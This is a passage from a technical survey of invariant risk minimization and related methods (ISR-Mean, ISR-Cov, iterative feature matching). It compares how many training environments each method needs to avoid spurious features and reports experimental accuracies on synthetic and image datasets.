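The theorem describes the exact minimum of the IRM objective, but the objective is non-convex, so a training algorithm can get stuck elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features alone allowed 71.9% accuracy, while the environmental ones allowed 99.8% as long as the correlations held.

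Over five runs, IRM behaved much like pooled ERM with up to six environments, and it failed badly when the researchers reversed the environmental means. With seven or more, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. This matches the theory well, but training was unstable. IRM often collapsed to the pooled ERM solution without careful tuning of the learning rate and penalty weight. It also sometimes found the invariant solution with only six environments, where a better-scoring solution exists according to the theory.

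Finding invariant features can be computationally hard. According to *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025), no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell whether a non-trivial linear invariant predictor exists, unless P = NP. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct problems with as few as two environments where exhaustive search finds the invariant direction from a moderate number of examples. Any fast algorithm that did the same would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that they assume is intractable.

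The Gaussian model is not one of these hard cases. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, solve it with ordinary linear algebra. Their first method, *ISR-Mean*, has three steps:

1. Calculate the average input among the positive examples in each environment.
2. Find the directions in which these averages don't vary between environments.
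3. Fit a classifier by pooled ERM using only those directions.

In the worked example, the underlying features have averages (0.5, 1, 0), (0.5, 0, 1) and (0.5, 1, 1) in the three environments, with the invariant feature listed first. Only the invariant feature has the same average in all three. With just the first two environments, the sum of the two environmental features would also look stable, because its average is 1 in both.

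ISR-Mean needs d_e + 1 environments with means in general position and makes no assumption about the variances. It also succeeds in the example where IRM selects the blend 3z_c + z_e, because the means in that example differ only in the environmental feature.

Wang, Si and colleagues compared the methods on synthetic data with five invariant features, five environmental features and 10,000 examples per environment. ISR-Mean matched the optimal invariant predictor once there were more than five environments. On the tasks closest to the Gaussian model, IRM needed more environments than ISR-Mean did. The data evidently contained enough information, so IRM's need for more environments probably comes from its objective or its training.

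### Environment labels and sample size

The learner is also assumed to know which environment each example came from. This is realistic for data from hospitals but less so for photographs collected from the web. If the learner treats two environments as one, it has one fewer equation for p.

ISR-Mean may work with environment labels for only some of the data. Wang, Si and colleagues applied it to the features of a neural network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds, treating water and land backgrounds as the two environments. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 62.9% for the original network, 76.1% after applying ISR-Mean with every environment label, and 73.4% with labels for a random tenth of the images. These results are evidence that the method is useful, but they don't test the threshold, because the network's features need not follow the Gaussian model.

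The assumption of unlimited data matters because both IRM and ISR-Mean depend on exact agreement between environments. Zhou and colleagues study a related linear model, in which the learner has to recover k invariant directions among d, from n examples in each of E environments. If the environments are diverse enough, the best possible expected squared error in the recovered directions is of the order

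$$\frac{k(d-k)}{nE}$$

so what counts is the total number of examples. Diversity matters too. In one version of their model, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how far apart the environments push the environmental features. Halving the separation quadruples the requirement.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the diversity of environments matters more than their number. But this version also requires the differences between environmental means to cover every environmental direction. E means have at most E − 1 independent differences, so covering d_e directions takes at least d_e + 1 environments. Diversity reduces the number of examples needed, but it doesn't lower this minimum when the means are the only way to tell which features are environmental.

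### What the variances reveal

In the Gaussian model, the covariance of the environmental features provides information beyond the means. Chen and colleagues point out that the model lets this covariance change only in scale. In every environment, the noise is equally strong in all environmental directions and independent between them.

The second method of Wang, Si and colleagues, *ISR-Cov*, uses this. It calculates the covariance of the inputs among positive examples in each of two environments and subtracts one from the other. The invariant features have the same covariance in both, so they cancel out. The difference depends only on the environmental features, and on all of them, because their variances all changed by the same amount. The directions in which the difference is zero are the invariant ones.

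In the worked example, two environments are enough to identify the invariant feature. The variances of the three features are (1, 1, 1) in the first environment and (1, 2, 2) in the second. The difference is (0, 1, 1), and the zero identifies the first feature as invariant. With the same two environments, IRM selected a predictor that fails on 70% of test cases.

IRM and methods that use only the means need more than d_e environments, but under the Gaussian model, two environments with different variances contain enough information to single out the invariant features, however large d_e is. In the synthetic tests, ISR-Cov matched the optimal invariant predictor with two or more environments whenever the variances differed.

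This shortcut relies heavily on the model. If the two environments have nearly equal variances, sampling noise can hide the difference, and Wang, Si and colleagues recommend combining several pairs of environments. If the noise changes in some environmental directions but not in others, the unchanged directions cancel out along with the invariant features, and ISR-Cov wrongly classifies them as invariant.

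## Whether randomly varied environments reduce the number needed

ISR-Cov needs only two environments in the Gaussian model, where the environmental noise can change only in overall strength. In real data, the light may vary much more than the vegetation at one wildlife camera and much less at another. Chen and colleagues let the noise change in almost any way, as long as part of the change is random. The number of environments their algorithm needs then grows roughly with the logarithm of d_e, the number of environmental features, while IRM can still fail with d_e environments.

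### Random training environments and reversed test environments

As before, the learner sees a linear mixture of invariant and environmental features, all Gaussian, with means that change sign with the label. The two labels are now equally common. The main change is to the covariance of the environmental features in environment e:

$$\Sigma_e = \bar\Sigma_e + G_e G_e^\top$$

The first part can be any covariance matrix, even one picked by an adversary. The second part is noise, where G_e is a d_e × d_e matrix of independent draws from N(0, 1), with fresh draws for each environment. Computer scientists call this approach *smoothed analysis*. An adversary sets the problem and random noise perturbs it, so a result that holds with high probability after the perturbation doesn't depend on an unlikely coincidence. The noise adds a variance of about d_e in a typical direction, which isn't small.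 But the fixed part can be much larger, because the results depend on its size only through the logarithm of D, an upper bound on its squared norm.

Each test environment is a copy of a training environment with the environmental mean reversed, so a background that appeared with cows in training now appears with camels. A predictor that uses only invariant features has the same error in both. The training environments are drawn at random, but an adversary picks the test environments. Dwork and colleagues also study how many randomly drawn environments are needed, without assuming a linear Gaussian model, but their guarantee is for new environments drawn from the same source.

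### Features that look the same given the label

IRM checks whether the average label, given the features, is the same in every environment. Chen and colleagues instead check whether the features, given the label, have the same distribution in every environment. For example, shape passes their check if the distribution of cow shapes is the same in every environment and the distribution of camel shapes is too.

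Several popular methods already worked this way, including *CORAL* (correlation alignment), which trains a classifier while penalising differences between environments in the means and covariances of its features. In the 2022 conference version of their paper, Chen and colleagues note that such methods were among the best on several image benchmarks but had no useful guarantee. The existing bounds relied on a measure of the distance between environments. When two environments have no inputs in common, as in those benchmarks, this measure takes its maximum value even for linear predictors, which makes the bounds vacuous.

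The two checks can disagree. The misleading direction p from the previous section passed IRM's check but fails the new one, because its mean and variance changed between environments. Conversely, if a disease looks the same on scans everywhere but is more common at some hospitals, the scan features pass the new check but fail IRM's.

Checking whether a feature's distribution given the label is the same across environments can also select the wrong features. In the example by Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes the label Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. Given Y, X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1 in both training environments, so it passes the check. X₁ has variance 5 given Y in one environment and 10 in the other, so it fails. The learner would keep X₂, which an adversary can then set to anything. The check suits problems in which the label produces the stable features, as a disease produces signs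 on a scan, but it can be badly wrong when the stable features produce the label.

### Iterative feature matching

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues, *iterative feature matching*, works as follows:

1. Split the training environments into separate groups.
2. Using the first group, find the largest set of perpendicular directions in which the covariance of the inputs, given the label, is the same in every environment of the group. Discard all other directions.
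3. Repeat on the remaining directions with the next group, until only r directions are left, where r is the number of invariant features.
4. Fit a classifier to these r directions by pooled ERM.

In symbols, round t looks for the projection U_t with the most rows such that

$$U_t\,\mathrm{Cov}_e(X_{t-1}\mid Y)\,U_t^\top = C_t \quad\text{for every environment } e \text{ in group } t$$

where X_{t−1} is what the earlier rounds kept and C_t is any fixed matrix. The rows must be perpendicular and have length 1, since otherwise the learner could make the covariances agree by shrinking the features to nothing.

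Requiring the *largest* projection preserves the invariant features. Their covariance is the same in every environment, so if a projection had lost an invariant direction, the learner could add one back to get a larger projection whose covariances still agree.

Environmental directions can pass a round by coincidence. Suppose two independent environmental features have variances 1 and 3 in one environment, and 3 and 1 in another. Their sum and their difference each have variance 4 in both environments, so either one passes on its own. The learner can't keep both, because the covariance between them changes from −2 to 2. With two environments, it therefore removes one of the two environmental directions and keeps the other.

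*Stationary subspace analysis* applies a similar search to time series. As described in *Algebraic Geometric Comparison of Probability Distributions* (2011), it divides a series into periods and looks for a projection whose mean and covariance are the same in every period. *Fano schemes of generic intersections and machine learning* (2013) uses algebraic geometry to determine how many periods are needed to identify the projection uniquely.

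### Why the groups must be separate

Suppose there are 1,024 environmental features and the learner matches 22 environments simultaneously. A direction in this 1,024-dimensional space has 1,023 degrees of freedom, and each environment after the first adds one equation. With only 21 equations, many environmental directions will usually have the same variance in all 22 environments.

Chen and colleagues give a rough count for matching everything at once, E > d/r, where d is the total number of features. With three invariant features, that is 343 environments. Even this looks too low, because a projection could keep two of the invariant features and replace the third with one environmental direction. Only that direction then has to match, and by the count above it can match until there are about as many environments as environmental features.

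With separate groups, the learner fixes a set of directions before it uses the next group, which then works like held-out data. Passing by coincidence in one group does not make a direction more likely to pass in another, and the learner can no longer replace it with one it discarded.

### Counting the environments

Chen and colleagues prove that if each group of environments is large enough, a round that starts with k environmental directions ends with fewer than (k + 1)/2. Starting from 1,024 directions, at most 512 remain after the first round and at most two after the ninth. A final group of three environments removes the last two, for a total of ten rounds, which is the base-2 logarithm of 1,024.

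But "large enough" is not a constant. Their Lemma 5.1 requires each group to have on the order of log d_e + log(D/d_e) environments. With about log d_e groups, and D at least d_e, the total is

$$O\Big(\log d_e\,\big[\log d_e + \log(D/d_e)\big]\Big)$$

The main figure, O(log d_e), is the number of rounds, with the size of each group treated as constant. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their notation for the group size omits logarithmic factors in D, r and d_e.

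The more detailed corollary gives a separate number of environments for each group. If the fixed part of the covariance is no larger than d_e and the unstated constant is 1, the ten groups need 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 14 and 3 environments, or 50 in all. If the constant is 25, the total is over 1,000, which is no improvement on IRM's threshold. The reduction is clearer with more features. With about a million features and a constant of 25, the corollary gives roughly 3,900 environments, while IRM needs over a million.

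The extra logarithm comes from the method of proof. Chen and colleagues lay a fine grid over all projections onto k environmental directions. They show that the probability of any fixed projection matching in E random environments shrinks exponentially in Ek(k − 1), and they add up these probabilities over the grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially in k(d_e − k) times a logarithm that reflects how fine the grid is. The sum is therefore small only if E is at least of the order of (d_e − k)/(k − 1) times that logarithm.

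A short linear algebra argument avoids the grid. It uses groups of two environments. Let Δ be the difference between the two environments' covariances on the k remaining environmental directions, and let W be the subspace of these directions that is left after the round.

- The random noise makes Δ invertible with probability 1.
- The covariances agree on W, so Δ sends every vector in W to a vector perpendicular to W.
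- Because Δ is invertible, these new vectors span as many dimensions as W does.
- Only k − dim W dimensions are perpendicular to W, so dim W is at most k/2.

Two fresh environments therefore remove at least half of the remaining environmental directions, whatever the value of D. Removing all of 1,024 directions takes at most 11 rounds, or 22 environments. So the O(log d_e) bound is correct with no hidden factors, provided that the learner has unlimited data and can find the largest matching projection.

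Finding it may be hard. In the 2022 version, Chen and colleagues propose a binary search over the number of directions, using gradient descent at each number to try to match the covariances. This problem is non-convex, like IRM's, and their theorem doesn't show that gradient descent solves it.

### Whether pooled ERM benefits too

Chen and colleagues prove a negative result for IRM and another for pooled ERM, because the comparison with these methods would be unfair if random covariances made the problem easier for every method.

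Their Theorem 4.2 concerns any linear classifier that is accurate enough in every training environment. Let μ_c be the mean of the invariant features and σ_c their standard deviation, and let the fixed part of the environmental covariance be σ₀² in every direction. If the classifier's accuracy in each training environment is at least

$$F\!\left(\frac{2\|\mu_c\|}{\min(\sigma_c,\sigma_0)}\right)$$

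where F is again the normal distribution function, then it is wrong at least half the time in every reversed test environment.

A classifier's accuracy depends on the average score it gives to positive examples, and the invariant features can contribute only a limited amount to that score. A classifier whose accuracy is above the threshold must therefore get at least half of its average score from the environmental features, so reversing them makes the average score zero or negative.

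The theorem applies to pooled ERM only when pooled ERM's accuracy reaches the threshold. With both standard deviations equal to 1 and ‖μ_c‖ = 0.1, the threshold is 58%, which a classifier with many environmental features available could easily exceed. With ‖μ_c‖ = 1, the threshold is 97.7%, so the theorem doesn't apply to a classifier with 95% accuracy. Chen and colleagues consider the condition reasonable because environmental features usually far outnumber invariant ones.

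They also assume that there are at most d_e environments, but their proof doesn't need this. If cows stood on grass in each of a million training environments, pooled ERM could meet the accuracy condition in all of them and then fail when the background reversed. The number of environments matters only indirectly, since it is harder for one classifier to exploit the environmental means in every environment when those means vary a lot.

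### One ellipse per environment

For IRM, Theorem 4.3 shows that if E ≤ d_e and the environmental means μ_e are linearly independent, there is a non-zero vector u such that

$$u^\top \Sigma_e u = u^\top \mu_e \quad \text{for every training environment } e$$

The left side is the variance of the feature u·z_e, and the right side is its mean among positive examples. Since the two are equal, the best coefficient for this feature is 2 in every environment. It therefore satisfies IRM's constraint, although it contains no invariant feature.

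In the original Gaussian model, each environment gave a linear equation. Here each gives a quadratic equation, whose solutions form an ellipsoid passing through the origin. The origin therefore solves every equation, but it is useless because u = 0 ignores the input. Chen and colleagues use topology to show that the ellipsoids also share another point. In two dimensions, the ellipsoids are ellipses. Two closed curves that cross, rather than just touch, must do so an even number of times, so ellipses that cross at the origin must also cross somewhere else.

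The two features with swapped variances show how this works. Let the environmental mean be (1, 0) in the environment with variances 1 and 3, and (0, 1) in the one with variances 3 and 1. The equations are

$$u_1^2 + 3u_2^2 = u_1, \qquad 3u_1^2 + u_2^2 = u_2$$

The only nonzero solution is u = (¼, ¼). This is a quarter of the sum of the two features, and it has mean ±¼ and variance ¼ in both environments.

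The theorem shows only that such a feature satisfies the constraint. Chen and colleagues say that IRM may select it when the environmental features are strong. A more general argument against IRM uses a slightly different predictor, which combines u·z_e with all the invariant features. This predictor also satisfies the constraint, and it has a lower logistic loss in every training environment than the invariant features alone. The predictor that minimises the IRM objective is therefore never the optimal invariant predictor under these conditions. With one invariant feature of mean 0.5 and variance 1, the combined predictor misclassifies 24% of examples in both training environments, compared with 31% for the invariant predictor. In the reversed environments, the combined predictor misclassifies 50%.

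In 2021, Chen and colleagues wrote that pooled ERM and IRM "cannot generalize" with far fewer than d_e environments. In the 2022 version, they wrote that the two methods "can fail" to find the optimal invariant predictor. The weaker wording fits the ERM theorem better because that theorem has an accuracy condition.

### Experiments with Gaussian data and noisy digits

Chen and colleagues first tested their algorithm, iterative feature matching, on data that resembled their model, with three invariant features, 32 environmental features and 1,000 examples per environment. They varied the number of training environments from 3 to 15. For the same number of environments, iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy, followed by CORAL. Both needed far fewer environments than IRM or pooled ERM. These results appear only in a chart.

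The environmental means came from a distribution centred on zero, so a mean and its reverse were equally likely. A reversed environment was therefore hard because it mirrored one the learner had trained on, not because it was unusual. Pooled ERM would probably have done better if tested on fresh random environments.

The second experiment used 60,000 images of handwritten digits, divided into 12 groups, with each group split into a training and a test environment. Each image had an added row of 28 noise pixels. The average noise depended on the digit in the same way in every training environment, but its covariance differed between them. In the test environments, the noise was unrelated to the digit. Judged by its averages alone, the noise would have looked like an invariant feature, so a method that compares means, such as ISR-Mean, would have found no difference between the training environments.

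On the digits, they trained networks with CORAL's penalty on every layer, using either a separate group of environments for each layer or all the environments for every layer. They didn't run the original algorithm because it chooses directions without using how well those directions predict the label, and they expected it to miss the useful features in a neural network. The table gives test accuracy for three networks, described by their layer widths.

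| Method | 24 | 128, 50, 24 | 24, 24, 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 58.6% | 56.0% | 62.1% |
| IRM | 59.0% | 56.1% | 62.3% |
| CORAL, last layer only | 69.1% | 65.2% | 67.2% |
| CORAL, separate groups | 69.1% | 75.5% | 70.6% |
| CORAL, all environments at every layer | 69.1% | 77.9% | 70.4% |

Matching at several layers helped most when the layers became narrower, as the theory suggests. When the layers had equal widths, it was hardly better than a network with a single layer. But using a separate group of environments for each layer, as the proof requires, did slightly worse than using all environments at every layer. Splitting only 12 environments among three layers made each group small, and the benefit of fresh environments may not have made up for that.

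The experiments have two limitations. Chen and colleagues chose the learning rates and penalty weights that gave the highest test accuracy, which a real user couldn't do. They did this for all the methods, and it seems unlikely to explain a gap of about 20 percentage points. They also ran each method five times on the same dataset, so their error bars don't show how much the results would vary with a new random set of environments.

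### Two environments can be enough

Chen and colleagues mention in an appendix that two environments are also enough in their model if the learner subtracts one covariance matrix from the other, as in ISR-Cov. Wang, Si and colleagues developed ISR-Cov independently. As they finished their paper, they noticed that Chen and colleagues had just added a similar algorithm in a revision of their own paper.

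Subtraction needs fewer environments than matching because it uses the whole covariance matrix. In the example with swapped variances, the sum of the two features has variance 4 in both environments, so it passes the matching test. But its covariance with the difference of the features changes from −2 to 2. Subtraction detects this change, whereas matching misses it because it discards the difference.

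Chen and colleagues call the subtraction algorithm "extremely brittle" and say that it can't be extended to other settings. They wanted to explain why feature matching works, since people use it with neural networks and real data. The subtraction algorithm can fail if, for example, the animals' shapes have the same distribution everywhere but the correlation between shape and background varies between places, even among cows. The shape features then no longer cancel out in the subtraction, so the learner may discard them. Those features would still pass the matching test, which depends only on the features being kept.

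The small number of environments needed also depends more on using covariances than on randomness. In the original Gaussian model, no environmental direction can pass the matching test if two environments have different variances, so one round is enough. In the more general model, some directions can pass by coincidence, and the random noise ensures that they don't keep passing.

### More classes instead of more environments

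Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, ask whether having more classes can make up for having fewer environments. With E environments, ISR-Mean finds at most E − 1 environmental directions, because it uses the averages of only one class. If there are K classes and the environmental means change differently for each, the learner can pool the directions found in all of them. It then needs

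$$E \ge \left\lceil \frac{d_e}{K} \right\rceil + 1$$

environments. The original model has two classes but gets no such discount, because one class is the mirror image of the other and adds no information. The discount also disappears if a new environment changes every class in the same way, for example by making all the photographs darker.

The table compares the counts for 1,024 environmental features, assuming unlimited data and each method's own conditions.

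| Method | What it compares | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | The best classifier | More than 1,024 |
| ISR-Mean | Average inputs in one class | 1,025 |
| ISR-Multiclass, ten classes | Average inputs in every class | 104 |
| Iterative feature matching | Covariances of the features kept | 22, by the argument above |
| ISR-Cov | Whole covariance matrices | 2 |

For regression, Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues propose a version that again needs d_e + 1 environments.

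### Subspace recovery on real data

Wang, Si and colleagues tested both of their original methods on features taken from trained neural networks. Besides the waterbirds, they used CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour and the two environments are men and women. They also used MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the environments are sentences with and without words such as "never". The table shows accuracy on the worst combination of class and environment, first with the network's own classifier and then with each method in its place.

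| Dataset and network | Original | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, pooled ERM | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA, pooled ERM | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI, pooled ERM | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| Waterbirds, features from CLIP | 53.0% | 71.8% | 55.8% |

ISR-Cov did best in the first three rows, as expected with only two environments, where the means can reveal just one environmental direction per class. The gain on CelebA came with a drop in average accuracy from 95.1% to 90.1%.

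The last row is for CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and captions, where ISR-Mean did much better than ISR-Cov. So using covariances doesn't always work better in practice, even when there are few environments. Both methods also added little to networks trained with group DRO, which already optimises for the worst group. Worst-group accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on two of the datasets and rose by two to three points on CelebA.

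### What the savings depend on

The most important condition is that the environmental covariance changes in every direction. The model's noise term guarantees this, but in reality all the hospitals in a training set might use the same scanner software, which leaves the same mark on every image. If the covariance of that mark is the same everywhere, neither covariance matching nor ISR-Cov can distinguish it from an invariant feature. The trained predictor could then fail at a new hospital with different software, in ways that couldn't be foreseen from the training data.

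Randomness helps less when only the means vary. *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022) studies environments with random Gaussian means. Its method finds the exact best worst-case predictor once there are as many environments as directions in which the means vary, so the number needed still grows linearly with the number of directions. But the paper also bounds how quickly the method's risk approaches the best possible as environments are added, whereas earlier analyses gave no guarantee below a threshold number of environments. A learner with 500 environments and 1,000 varying directions may therefore get some benefit, though not the exact best predictor.

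With limited data, estimated covariances never agree exactly, so the learner must also decide how much disagreement to tolerate. The theory allows the random part of the covariance to be tiny compared with the fixed part while barely increasing the number of environments needed, but detecting such small differences could take an enormous number of examples from each environment. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) takes a step towards more realistic guarantees. For environments that differ by linear perturbations, it uses the remaining differences between the learned features' means to bound how far those features can be from true invariance given the label.

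The algorithm also needs r, the number of invariant features, to determine when to stop. With unlimited data, the learner could do without r by continuing until a fresh group of environments removes no features, which would require one extra group. With noisy estimates, the stopping point would be harder to recognise. The learner could stop too early and keep environmental features, or use too strict a criterion for a match and discard invariant ones.

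All these theorems also assume that the inputs are a linear mixture of the underlying features, so that a linear projection can separate them. Chen and colleagues call non-linear mixtures the natural next case to study.

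## Whether training environments constrain a non-linear predictor elsewhere

A linear predictor uses the same coefficients everywhere, so its behaviour in the training environments determines its behaviour in a new one. A neural network can follow one rule on inputs like those in training and another elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues used this to construct a predictor that is almost perfectly invariant in training and behaves like pooled ERM in most other environments.

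They keep the Gaussian model, but the inputs can now be any function of the underlying features that loses no information, and the predictor can be any function of the inputs. The simplified version of their Theorem 6.1, used below, sets the variance of the environmental features to 1.

### Two rules in one predictor

The construction starts with a ball of radius √(εd_e) around every training mean μ_e, where ε is any number above 1. It adds a second ball around the mirror image −μ_e, because examples with a negative label cluster there. The predictor then follows two rules:

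- If the environmental features lie inside any ball, ignore them and use the optimal invariant predictor.
- If they lie outside all the balls, use every feature, with the coefficients that pooled ERM would choose.

The balls hold nearly all the training data because distances vary little in high dimensions. With d_e = 100, a typical example is about 10 units from its mean, and with ε = 2 the radius is 14.1. The share of training inputs outside the balls is at most

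$$p = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_e\,\min(\varepsilon-1,\,(\varepsilon-1)^2)}{8}\right)$$

which is e^(−12.5) here. The predictor therefore departs from the invariant one on at most about 4 training inputs in a million.

### Why the IRM penalty stays small

Inside the balls, the coefficients of the environmental features have no effect, and those of the invariant features are already optimal. Only inputs outside the balls contribute to the slope that IRM squares and penalises, so the slope is at most proportional to p, and the penalty is at most proportional to p². If the training means have length 30, the penalty is below 6 × 10⁻⁸ by the bound in the proof.

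The exact IRM constraint would still exclude this predictor, because its penalty isn't zero. In the penalised version, the result depends on the weight λ. Suppose that pooled ERM's rule lowers the loss by g on average for inputs outside the balls. The total saving is then about pg, and the penalty costs at most λp²C, where C is about 4,000 in this example. The constructed predictor therefore has a better objective than the invariant one if

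$$\lambda < \frac{g}{pC}$$

With g = 0.1 and 100 environmental features, this guarantees a better objective only for λ below about 7, but with 200 features it does so for λ up to about a million. So for any fixed λ, the constructed predictor has the better objective once there are enough environmental features.

With finite data, the two predictors may be impossible to tell apart. A training set of 100,000 examples would contain, on average, fewer than one input outside the balls. If it contains none, the two predictors give identical outputs on every training example, so any objective calculated from those outputs has the same value for both. Rosenfeld and colleagues make a similar point about V-REx. With error rates as the risks, the variance it penalises is at most p²/4.

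### Where a new environment falls

Let δ measure how far the new environmental mean is from the balls. If its distance from every training mean and every mirror image is at least (√ε + δ)√d_e, the predictor matches pooled ERM on all but a share

$$q = \frac{2E}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\delta}\,e^{-\delta^2}$$

of the new inputs. With ten training environments and δ = 3, the required distance is about 44 units, and q is about 0.05%.

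The proof places each ball inside a half-space and bounds the chance that a new input lands there. It uses d_e as the variance along a single direction, when the correct value is 1, so the bound is valid but very loose. With the correct variance, the same argument gives the same 0.05% at a distance of only about 18 units.

That makes the result much stronger. In the paper's simulations of the linear case, each component of the environmental means had a variance of 4, so two such means are typically about 28 units apart when d_e = 100. Even an ordinary new environment from the same source would then fall outside the balls, and the predictor would be invariant only in the training environments and their mirror images. Pooled ERM may well do fine in an ordinary new environment, so the failure matters mainly when correlations reverse.

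For that case, the theorem has two more conditions. First, pooled ERM's use of the environmental features must work reasonably well in every training environment. Formally, its coefficients b for those features must satisfy b·μ_e ≥ 2(1 − γ)‖μ_e‖² for some γ below 1. Second, the new mean must be a reversed combination −Σα_eμ_e of the training means, with

$$\sum_{e}\alpha_e\|\mu_e\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\|\mu_c\|^2/\sigma_c^2 + |\beta_0|/2 + \sigma_{\mathrm{ERM}}}{1-\gamma}$$

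Here β₀ is the log-odds of the positive label, and σ_ERM is the standard deviation of pooled ERM's score given the label. If both conditions hold and the new mean is far enough away, the error rate exceeds 97.5% − q.

The predictor still works as intended if the new mean is exactly −μ₁. The new inputs then cluster at −μ₁ and μ₁, which are both centres of balls, so the predictor ignores the environmental features. This covers the reversed test environments of Chen and colleagues. The predictor fails if the reversed mean is also much longer than any training mean. Suppose all the training means have length 30, the invariant features have a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and the labels are equally common. A new mean of −3μ₁ is then at least 60 units from every centre. If pooled ERM's coefficients have length 60, the last condition holds for any γ below about 0.97. The predictor's error would be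 16% at −μ₁ and over 97% at −3μ₁.

### Whether covering the space makes IRM unnecessary

Rosenfeld and colleagues concede that training environments could guarantee good performance if they approximately covered the space of possible environments. But they argue that pooled ERM or robust optimisation would then do just as well, so IRM would be unnecessary.

In high dimensions, covering the space takes an impractical number of training environments. Suppose there are 100 environmental features, and every possible mean of length up to 30 must lie within 18 units of a training mean or its mirror image. Comparing volumes shows that this requires at least (30/18)¹⁰⁰/2 environments, which is more than 10²¹.

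The claim about robust optimisation is sound. Min-max ERM minimises the highest training risk, which is close to the highest possible risk if every possible environment closely resembles some training environment. The claim does not hold in general for pooled ERM, because pooled ERM also depends on how common each environment is. In the earlier cow example, pooled ERM can pick the background-based predictor even when the training set includes reversed environments.

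Coverage does suffice for pooled ERM if the invariant features contain everything the input reveals about the label. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call such features "fully informative" and argue that most human-labelled datasets have them, since people label the animal and not the background. They prove for linear classification that pooled ERM and IRM both reach the lowest possible maximum error if three conditions hold:

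- A gap separates the invariant features of the two classes.
- The features are bounded.
- Every combination of invariant and environmental features that can occur in a new environment also occurs in training.

Both methods fail if the environmental feature takes new values. In their two-feature example, the invariant feature is 0 or 1 and equals the label, and the environmental feature is 0 or 1 and usually agrees with it. A classifier that adds the first feature to half of the second, and predicts 1 when the total is at least 0.75, makes no training errors. But if the environmental feature is −1, a positive example scores only 0.5 and the classifier gets it wrong. More training environments with values of 0 and 1 would never reveal this error.

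Training environments can fail to constrain even a linear classifier elsewhere. Ahuja and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible maximum error if the invariant features can take values not seen in training. Several boundaries separate the training classes equally well, and the training data don't determine which is right in the gap between the classes.

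### Existence and training

Theorem 6.1 proves that a bad predictor that scores well exists, but not that training finds it. A network would have to learn the distances to 20 centres to reduce the loss slightly on 4 inputs in a million, and gradient descent would have almost no signal for learning them. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested trained IRM predictors only in the linear case.

The weak signal doesn't favour the invariant predictor either. Outside the balls, a network's behaviour depends mostly on its architecture and on how training extends what it learned inside them. This can help. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite a result that infinitely wide two-layer networks extrapolate linear functions correctly when the training data are diverse enough. In the two-feature example, gradient descent also slowly comes to ignore the environmental feature, although infinitely many other classifiers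 have zero training error.

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, work out what trained models retain under different penalties. In their simplest model, a feature's coefficient is the product of two learned weights. Let a be the feature's correlation with the label, w the strength of weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) and s the feature's sensitivity to the environment. A penalty that is quadratic in the weights eliminates the feature once its strength exceeds

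$$\lambda_c = \frac{a^2/w - w}{s}$$

With a = 0.5 and w = 0.1, the threshold is 2.4 for a shortcut with s = 1 and 24 for a stable feature with s = 0.1. Any penalty strength between these values removes the shortcut and keeps the stable feature. A quartic penalty shrinks the shortcut but never removes it.

This describes training much more directly than Theorem 6.1 does, and experiments with small networks support it. But the calculation assumes that the sensitivity s is known. According to the paper, finitely many training environments don't determine the sensitivities uniquely without further structural assumptions or causal knowledge.

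### Networks that fit the training data too well

A more ordinary way for a large network to pass IRM's test is to fit its training data almost perfectly, which makes the IRMv1 penalty small whichever features the network uses. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the training risks sum to at most δ, the penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how fast the slope of the risk can change. The slope must be small where the risk is close to zero, because a steep slope that can only change gradually would take the risk below zero, which is impossible.

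Their remedy is to apply the negative weights of risk extrapolation to the penalty. They square the slope for each example before averaging, so the penalty for a mixture of environments is the weighted average of the separate penalties. One version, "mm", then takes the highest penalty over mixtures whose weights can be slightly negative. The other, "v", adds the variance of the penalties across environments.

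In a small linear model with two similar training environments, the mm version reduced the error in the invariant coefficients from 0.80 to 0.22. The gains were smaller in image networks with about 12 million parameters:

| Test accuracy | Coloured MNIST | Coloured FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
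| IRMv1, "v" version | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |
| IRMv1, "mm" version | 66.8% | 73.5% | 72.7% | 59.0% |

PACS contains images in different styles, and VLCS contains images from different sources. Pooled ERM did best on PACS. For the two coloured datasets, Yoshida and Slavakis selected models using data from the test environment.

Risk extrapolation rests on the added assumption that future changes are larger versions of those seen in training. Its extrapolated environments reweight the training data and contain no new inputs. They can expose a correlation that varies a little across the training environments, but they give no information about how the predictor behaves on inputs absent from the training data.

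### Compressing the features

Ahuja and colleagues add an *information bottleneck*. Among the predictors that satisfy IRM's constraint and have low enough risk, they choose the one whose output has the lowest entropy. In practice, they penalise the variance of the output. In the two-feature example, a predictor that uses both features has a higher-entropy output than one that uses only the invariant feature, so the bottleneck removes the environmental feature.

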